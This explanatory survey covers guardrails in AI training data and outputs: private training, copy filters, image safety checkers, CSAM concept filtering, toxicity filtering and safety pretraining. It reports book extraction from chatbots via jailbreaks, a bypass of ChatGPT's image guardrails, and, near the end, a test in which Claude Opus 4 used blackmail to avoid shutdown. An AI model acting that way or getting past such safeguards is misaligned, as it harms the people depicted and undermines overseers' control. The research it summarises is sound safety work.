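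Google concludes that private training today yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. The fall on TriviaQA is still what the mathematics would predict, since many trivia answers appear in only a few places.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) report that private models tend to make up false facts rather than leave out the ones they haven't learned. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles, split these into individual claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 2, which had the same training data as VaultGemma but twice the parameters, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored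 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. One likely cause is that noise in training spreads the model's predictions over more candidate tokens, including wrong ones.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on invented facts to test how often a fact must appear before the model learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even at that frequency. These thresholds are a poor guide to pretraining at scale, since VaultGemma has learned many common facts at a much stricter ε, presumably because its batches are so large. They are more relevant to a hospital or law firm fine-tuning a model on a small collection of private records.

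VaultGemma still seems to be the largest publicly released language model whose pretraining was fully private. Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software it used. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal information during ordinary pretraining.

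### Filters that block copies

A copy-blocking filter compares a model's output with a collection of known text and stops anything that matches. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has one. According to GitHub's documentation, it checks each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, against an index of GitHub's public repositories. Users can choose to have Copilot discard matches or show them with a link to the original and its licence. Fewer than 1% of suggestions match. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub updates it only every few months. Some Copilot products can show references but can't block matches.

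*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) examines whether blocking exact copies is enough. The researchers built a filter called MemFree, which checks before the model adds each token whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token. The filter stores the forbidden runs in a compressed form that never misses a run on the list but occasionally blocks one that isn't on it. For an 800-gigabyte training set, a list of the runs that occurred at least ten times took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

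MemFree made the output less similar to the training data, especially for passages that appeared in it many times. But it often changed only one token in every ten or so, and the model then carried on with the memorised passage. The results contained misspellings, altered punctuation or occasional synonyms, but a human reader would still have recognised them as copies. Similarly, Copilot responded to ordinary prompts with well-known code containing small errors or different spacing, which its own filter let through. Deliberate attempts to get around the filter also succeeded easily.

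When Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies as memorised text, they found twice as much of it in some tests as when they counted only exact copies. They warn that their measure of similarity is imprecise and may count some texts that a person would not consider copies. A filter that used this measure to block everything resembling existing text would also block stock phrases and the standard ways of writing a simple program.

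### Books from commercial models

More recent studies have recovered much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers had estimated for the worst case. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B produced a copy of the first Harry Potter novel that was a 99.2% match to the original. These tests used open-weight models with no output filter.

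Commercial chatbots do have safeguards. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They measured how much of the same novel each model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

| Model | Share of the novel reproduced | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
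| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

These are the best results for an exceptionally popular book. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model and caution against ranking the companies by these figures. Newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the results show that a commercial model's safeguards can fail to stop even a book-length copy, and that two of the models would produce one without a jailbreak.

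Later training can also bring suppressed text back. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning activates word-for-word recall of copyrighted books.

### Court rulings on memorised text

A German court has treated the text a model memorises as itself a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced when asked simple questions. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and that their output depends on what the user asks.

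On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics by storing them in the model and delivering them to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). An exception in copyright law for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who had typed the prompts, and ordered the company to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics in Germany. An appeal is pending, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

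If the ruling stands, an output filter will not be enough in Germany, because even a perfect one leaves the lyrics in the model's parameters. In the United States, the output may matter more. In 2025, two federal judges ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Authors who can show such copying may have a stronger case.

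### Private facts and famous texts

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the model, while a copy-blocking filter guarantees that certain strings do not appear in its output. These guarantees suit different kinds of text.

Private training at ε = 2 gives good protection to a home address that occurs in only one email. Whatever the wording of the question or the answer, training on the email makes the model at most 7.4 times as likely to reveal the address, ignoring δ. For a song lyric that occurs on a thousand web pages, the effective ε is 2,000, which makes the bound meaningless. Carlini and colleagues therefore describe differential privacy as ineffective against the memorisation of highly repeated text.

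A filter is better suited to the lyric. The developer can add it to the list of blocked text, which guarantees that no exact run of ten tokens from it will reach the user, although a near copy might. The address is harder to block. The 1.6-gigabyte version of MemFree would have missed it, because it stored only runs that occurred at least ten times. A complete list would have taken 40.5 gigabytes and still let the address through if it was formatted differently.

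The choice also depends on who has access to the model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) observes that private training protects against someone who has the model's parameters, while users of an online service see only its outputs. A company that keeps its parameters secret may therefore give up more of the model's ability than necessary by training privately. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on a filter and has to prevent memorisation during training.

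## Explicit images: filtered training sets and safety checkers

Developers of image generators can remove violent and sexual images from the training data, or check each finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, both from 2022, are early examples. Each learned to turn written prompts into pictures from a huge collection of captioned images from the web. DALL·E 2 ran only on OpenAI's servers, while anyone could download Stable Diffusion.

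### DALL·E 2's data filter

OpenAI built classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content in its training data. For each category, staff wrote a definition and gathered a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes, so OpenAI looked for the images that would improve it most.

To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every harmful image it could recognise, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. To find harmful images that the classifier still missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those too.

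The final filter favoured recall over precision because OpenAI reasoned that teaching the model more later would be much easier than making it forget something. The filter removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

As a test, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent content when prompted for it, though OpenAI did not publish how much less.

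### Correcting the balance of men and women

The filter also amplified the model's gender bias, which OpenAI had not expected. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, but the filtered model drew almost only men. This happened because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

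To correct this, OpenAI gave each remaining image a weight in the training loss. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and calculated:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The weight is high for kinds of image that the filter removed disproportionately. OpenAI illustrated the problem with a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. With a classifier that can tell only cats from dogs, the formula gives these weights:

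| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| P(unfiltered \| image) | 43% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share after weighting | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories such as cats and dogs.

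With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. Word counts are only a rough measure of what a model draws, but the reweighted model's pictures also came much closer to those of the unfiltered model. Reweighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it cannot restore the variety in the pictures that the filter removed.

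For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less selective. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. The system also relied on safeguards outside the image model, including refusals by ChatGPT.

### Removing near-duplicate images

Image generators can memorise training examples, as language models do. OpenAI tested a predecessor of DALL·E 2 on 50,000 prompts from its training data and found a few hundred images that copied the originals. Almost all were simple graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training data. One was a drawing of a clock that appeared there many times with the hands in different positions.

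Checking every pair of images for duplicates would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. If the clusters are of equal size, this cuts the work by a factor of about 1,000. On a small subset of the data, the method found 85% of duplicate pairs and missed the rest because the two images were in different clusters. Repeating the process with five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%.

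Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this might make the model worse, but human judges slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained on the smaller set. When OpenAI repeated the test with the 50,000 prompts, it found no copies, even when it compared each output with the whole training set.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion came with a separate safety checker for finished images. The checker uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching description get similar lists. It compares the numbers for each new picture with stored numbers for a set of forbidden concepts, and blocks the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds a threshold set by hand for that concept.

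The developers kept the list of concepts secret to make the checker harder to reverse-engineer, according to a copy of the version 1.5 model card on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. A model card describes a model's training, performance and limits. *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a different checker, counts 17 unsafe concepts and criticises the lack of documentation about what they are. Secrecy made it hard for honest users to know what the checker would block, and it offered little protection against misuse because people who run the open code on their own computers can leave the checker out.

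Stability AI's repository for Stable Diffusion version 2 includes a change labelled "disable safety checker". In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a forum thread at the teaching organisation fast.ai, a user whose Twitter bot posted generated images noticed that the checker seemed to be off by default and asked how to restore it.

### Filtered data in version 2

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI moved the guardrail to the training data, filtering out images likely to be unsafe. The data came from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images. Stability AI used a classifier from LAION, the organisation that made the collection, to estimate the probability that each image was unsafe. It removed every image with an estimate above 0.1, a threshold its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls "conservative". Two weeks later, Stability AI raised the threshold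 to 0.98 for version 2.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*.

| Base model | Images removed if the estimate is above | Training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 0.1 | 1,400,000 |
| Version 2.1 | 0.98 | a further 220,000, starting from 2.0 |

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explained that the strict filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false alarms. The filter discards even pictures that the classifier rates 90% likely to be harmless when it is set to 0.1. When set to 0.98, it discards only those rated almost certain to be explicit, so it probably lets through more explicit images.

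Users also complained that version 2.0 no longer imitated particular artists when asked, but the filter did not cause this. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the company had not removed those artists from the data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the change came from replacing OpenAI's CLIP with a version trained on LAION's data, which contained fewer artists and celebrities.

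Other users accused Stability AI of censorship. Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on sexual content themselves. The company had made version 2.1 by fine-tuning version 2.0, using about a sixth as many training updates as 2.0 had taken, which showed how easily further training could change the effects of the filter.

### Combining permitted concepts

Mostaque gave another reason for the filter: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", is a label for sexual and other explicit material.) Fortune (2022) reported that he thought the company had to prevent the model from generating either children or pornography.

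Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, an ability called composition. A model trained on photographs of astronauts and photographs of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if no training picture shows one. Similarly, a model that has learned from images of children and from adult sexual content may be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without having seen any. Removing known abuse images from the training data is necessary but may not be enough.

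American law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by two elements, sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18. To prevent a model from combining them, a developer has to remove at least one from the training data. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow their recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

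A more drastic option is to remove all images of people from the training data. GLIDE's developers trained one version this way and could not get it to draw a person. This filtering seems to prevent misuse by prompting, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

### How well removing children works

Creţu and colleagues studied removing images of children from training sets, and first tested whether software can find them. They compared more than 20 detection methods, which examined images, captions or both. On about 10,000 labelled images of people, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children. It also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children, so only about a third of the images it flagged showed a child. At the scale of commercial training sets, a 6% miss rate would leave millions of images of children in the data.

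The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on two datasets, with and without the filter. Testing with real abuse material would be illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Human raters judged whether each picture showed one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

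The researchers measured how many attempts, n, it takes for this chance to reach 95%. That number is small for an unprotected model and would be impractically large for a secure one.

With ordinary prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on one dataset and 9 on the other. The figure of 12 implies a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt. Automated prompt-writing reduced the numbers to 9 and 7. The filter had some effect, since raters were much less confident that the pictures showed children, and the people in them looked seven or eight years older on average. But the filter alone would delay a determined user by only a few minutes.

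Filtering gave weaker protection on the larger dataset, probably because more pictures of children got past the filter. Creţu and colleagues expect commercial models, which train on far more data, to be even easier to misuse. They chose to remove pictures of children partly because "sexually explicit" is harder to define than "under 18". They did not test Stability AI's approach of removing sexual content and keeping pictures of children. Other researchers have found that Stable Diffusion 2 can still produce sexually explicit images.

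Filtering protected open-weight models less. After 16 minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. To test a perfect filter, the researchers used a Pokémon character that first appeared after an earlier version of Stable Diffusion had finished training. None of their prompts produced the character, but after they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 out of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, which required the model to combine the two concepts. Even perfect filtering therefore can't stop people who can change the weights, though it can stop those who only write prompts.

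Removing images of children also affected related subjects. On one of the datasets, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground pictures contained children and were removed. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother". A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these side effects and introduced others.

### Checks in current image services

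Commercial image services now combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the model's safeguards as an extension of those for the previous version. OpenAI's image safeguards include Safety Reasoner, a model that judges content against a written policy. OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. Safety reasoning can take a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

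These safeguards can fail. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard got past ChatGPT's guardrails and generated sexualised images of both invented and real people (*OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass*, 2026). Mindgard notified OpenAI that month and published its findings in February. The test shows that the model could still produce these images and that users' protection depended on the checks around it, but it doesn't establish how often such attempts succeed.

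OpenAI uses hash matching to detect abuse images that users upload. This method compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. It can't recognise new material, so OpenAI has also used a classifier made by Thorn.

### OpenAI's classifier for new abuse images

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier, free to vetted organisations. Tech Policy Press describes two main ways to build such a tool. One combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, so developers don't need to train on illegal images, but it can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity. The other trains a classifier on real abuse material, which OpenAI did in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such images. OpenAI's classifier also gives a separate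 signal for images that may be AI-generated.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Precision would be about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52), so reviewers would look at about half as many images for each case they find. This matters because the work can harm their mental health.

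Three companies tested the classifier before its release, but their figures measure different things:

| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| fal | reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images |
| invideo AI | one in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children |

The first figure measures precision, and the third measures recall for one kind of image. The second depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier. Even high-confidence flags can be wrong, so people still need to review them. Organisations that want access must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

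*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a large racial gap in the results that OpenAI (2026) published in the classifier's model card. The main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, between two and a half and four times the rate for the other groups. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

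Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing the gap and call on it to investigate the causes. They caution that American racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance, and that OpenAI depends on datasets supplied by others. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the United Kingdom's Child Abuse Image Database, may perform quite differently. Only the companies that make them can check, because no other developer has published a model card for such a classifier.

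## Toxic language and bad conduct: removing the examples from training

Language models learn insults, threats and slurs from the web text they train on. Developers can delete abusive text before training, as developers of image models delete explicit pictures, and a model trained this way is less abusive by default. But experiments since 2021 have found that it can also be worse at handling text about minorities and recognising abuse, and sometimes easier to misuse.

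### A training filter and an output filter on the same model

The earliest filters were word lists. The filter for C4, the collection of web text mentioned earlier, deleted every page that contained any term from a public list of "bad words", including pages that used the term harmlessly. Developers later turned to classifiers such as Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores a text from 0 to 1 by the probability that readers would find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

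*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of guardrail on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The training filter removed C4 documents whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained. The output filter used a separate classifier to check up to four candidate answers. It returned the first that looked almost certainly harmless or, if none did, the least toxic of the four.

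Each model continued the openings of 100,000 web texts 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Guardrail | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than the strictest training filter, and it left the model unchanged. The model trained on the filtered data predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model with a third of the parameters. The filtered model's loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones.

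Human raters agreed that the guardrails reduced toxicity. After the strongest measures, they judged most of the continuations that still scored high for toxicity to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations with toxicity scores above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Tightening the filter further to lower the score might mostly suppress harmless text.

### Text by and about minorities

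Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two biases in these examples. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Because much real abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are also common in text that annotators correctly label as toxic. A classifier learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity, and guardrails that rely on it make the same mistake.

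Xu and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One technique uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes. It raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. Another technique, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

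Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern with their training filter. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

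An output filter can be just as biased without this showing up in the loss. Suppose the model produces a text x with probability p(x), and the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system then produces x with probability of at least ε · p(x), so for a text of n tokens

increase in loss per token ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/ε)

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore reject 99% of the 100-token texts about actresses and barely change the loss on them. Welbl and colleagues warn that a small gap in loss does not prove that the bias is small. Human judgements are more informative. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare completions and found that every technique, including an output filter, was more likely to change the subject if the prompt was in African-American English.

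### Seven current filters on the same sentences

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined whether newer tools have the same problem. They ran four pretraining filters and three external filters on about 308,000 sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pretraining filters were a list of slurs, the sexual-vocabulary list used for C4, and two classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. The external filters were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

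The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because two filters that each flag a random 10% of sentences will agree 82% of the time, yet their κ is 0. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (κ = 0.60), but Llama Guard agreed less with MD-Judge (0.34) and Qwen3Guard (0.30). The C4 word list, which ignores context, had a κ of about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so what these modern models flag overlaps considerably with what the list flags. The other three pretraining filters agreed only weakly with any external filter.

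Filters disagree partly because their developers define harm differently. Among sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, 68.6% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the pretraining filters do not look for.

Flag rates also varied with the people a sentence mentioned. The rates below are high because they cover only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged.

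| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The largest gap was between regions. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe. Contrary to the general pattern, the slur list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than others.

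These comparisons don't hold the rest of the sentence constant. If sexual advertising mentions some groups more than others, part of the gap between groups comes from the advertising. This may explain why Dolma flagged only 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans and HateBERT 0.4%, while the list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3%.

Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the pretraining filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the external filters flagged. These figures are not general false-alarm rates, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.46). Still, a developer who uses both kinds of filter may suppress harmless text about the same groups both in training and in use.

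### Losing the ability to recognise abuse

A model trained on filtered text may also be less useful for moderating other people's posts. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text, then fine-tuned them for tasks such as detecting hate speech and answering questions. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. The models best at recognising toxic text were trained on data that had passed through an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

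Filtering C4 for toxicity also affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with abuse:

| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The stricter filters left less training data, which may explain part of the decline. Toxic documents were also longer and better written, on average, than others. Books in particular combine careful prose with strong language and erotic scenes, so a toxicity filter removes some of the best text in the collection.

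### Adding toxic text on purpose

Some toxic text in pretraining might make later correction easier if a model has to know what abuse is in order to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with a series of 1-billion-parameter models. All of them trained on the same amount of C4, while posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, made up 0% to 25% of each model's data.

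Their explanation concerns how models store concepts. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activity, a vector vᵢ of length 1. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

An entanglement of 0 means a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others. If toxicity and slang had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model away from toxicity would also push it strongly away from slang. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more concepts than dimensions. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, the average entanglement cannot fall below 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the toy model's training data were more entangled than common ones, but they became less entangled as the researchers added examples.

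The language models seemed to follow the same pattern. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. The difference averaged about one percentage point, but the 4chan model had more components that were especially good at the task, and a developer would adjust those components.

The researchers then tried several ways of correcting the models. Steering shifts the activity of the 30 most informative components away from toxicity while the model writes. DPO fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by the loss on ordinary web text.

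| Correction | No 4chan: toxicity / loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity / loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less of its ability to predict text. The lowest toxicity score in the table, 2.6, came with a large increase in loss. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering of the 4chan model worked about as well as medium steering of the clean one. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% of the time on the clean model. Without steering,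 the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again above that share. Li and colleagues caution that the best share for other models has to be found by experiment. The method also depends on someone applying the steering, because an open-weight model run without it would be more abusive than one trained without 4chan data.

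### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject matter but change how the training data presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They had a language model rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the dangers or the history. For instance, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about ethics.

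Finally, they inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful passages. The model learns to predict the marker near harmful text, as it would any other token. When the model writes an answer, the software checks how likely the marker is to follow each candidate continuation and discards the half of the candidates for which it is most likely.

After ordinary safety fine-tuning, every version refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The versions now differed widely:

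| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | about 8% |

Removing all the harmful material made the model slightly worse than leaving it all in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. A difference of five percentage points between two small models is modest evidence, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a similar result. Under ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe data throughout were the least safe, and those first given rewritten or labelled material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest.

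The large gains came from the additions, and the timing of the markers mattered. When Maini and colleagues introduced the markers only in fine-tuning, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, nearly four times as many as when they used the markers from the start.

Other results are more favourable to removal. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied very small models trained on text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance as much but reduced bias less, so the benefit did not come just from shrinking the data. Rewriting the toxic sentences barely reduced bias, possibly because the larger model that rewrote them introduced its own biases. By contrast, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026)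 reports that rewriting substantially reduced toxic output, with a negligible effect on other tasks. Rewriting may therefore work better against abusive wording than against stereotypes.

### Text about how AI behaves

Training data also includes a lot of writing about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. A model that learns from this text to expect AI systems to misbehave might misbehave itself. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the goals that developers intended. Anthropic has given this explanation for a test in which its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, mainly blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

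In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the main pretraining data. For the other two, they added invented articles, stories and papers to the ordinary data, amounting to about 1% of the total. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly under pressure for one model and well for the other.

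Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one set.

| Training data | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
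| Examples of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

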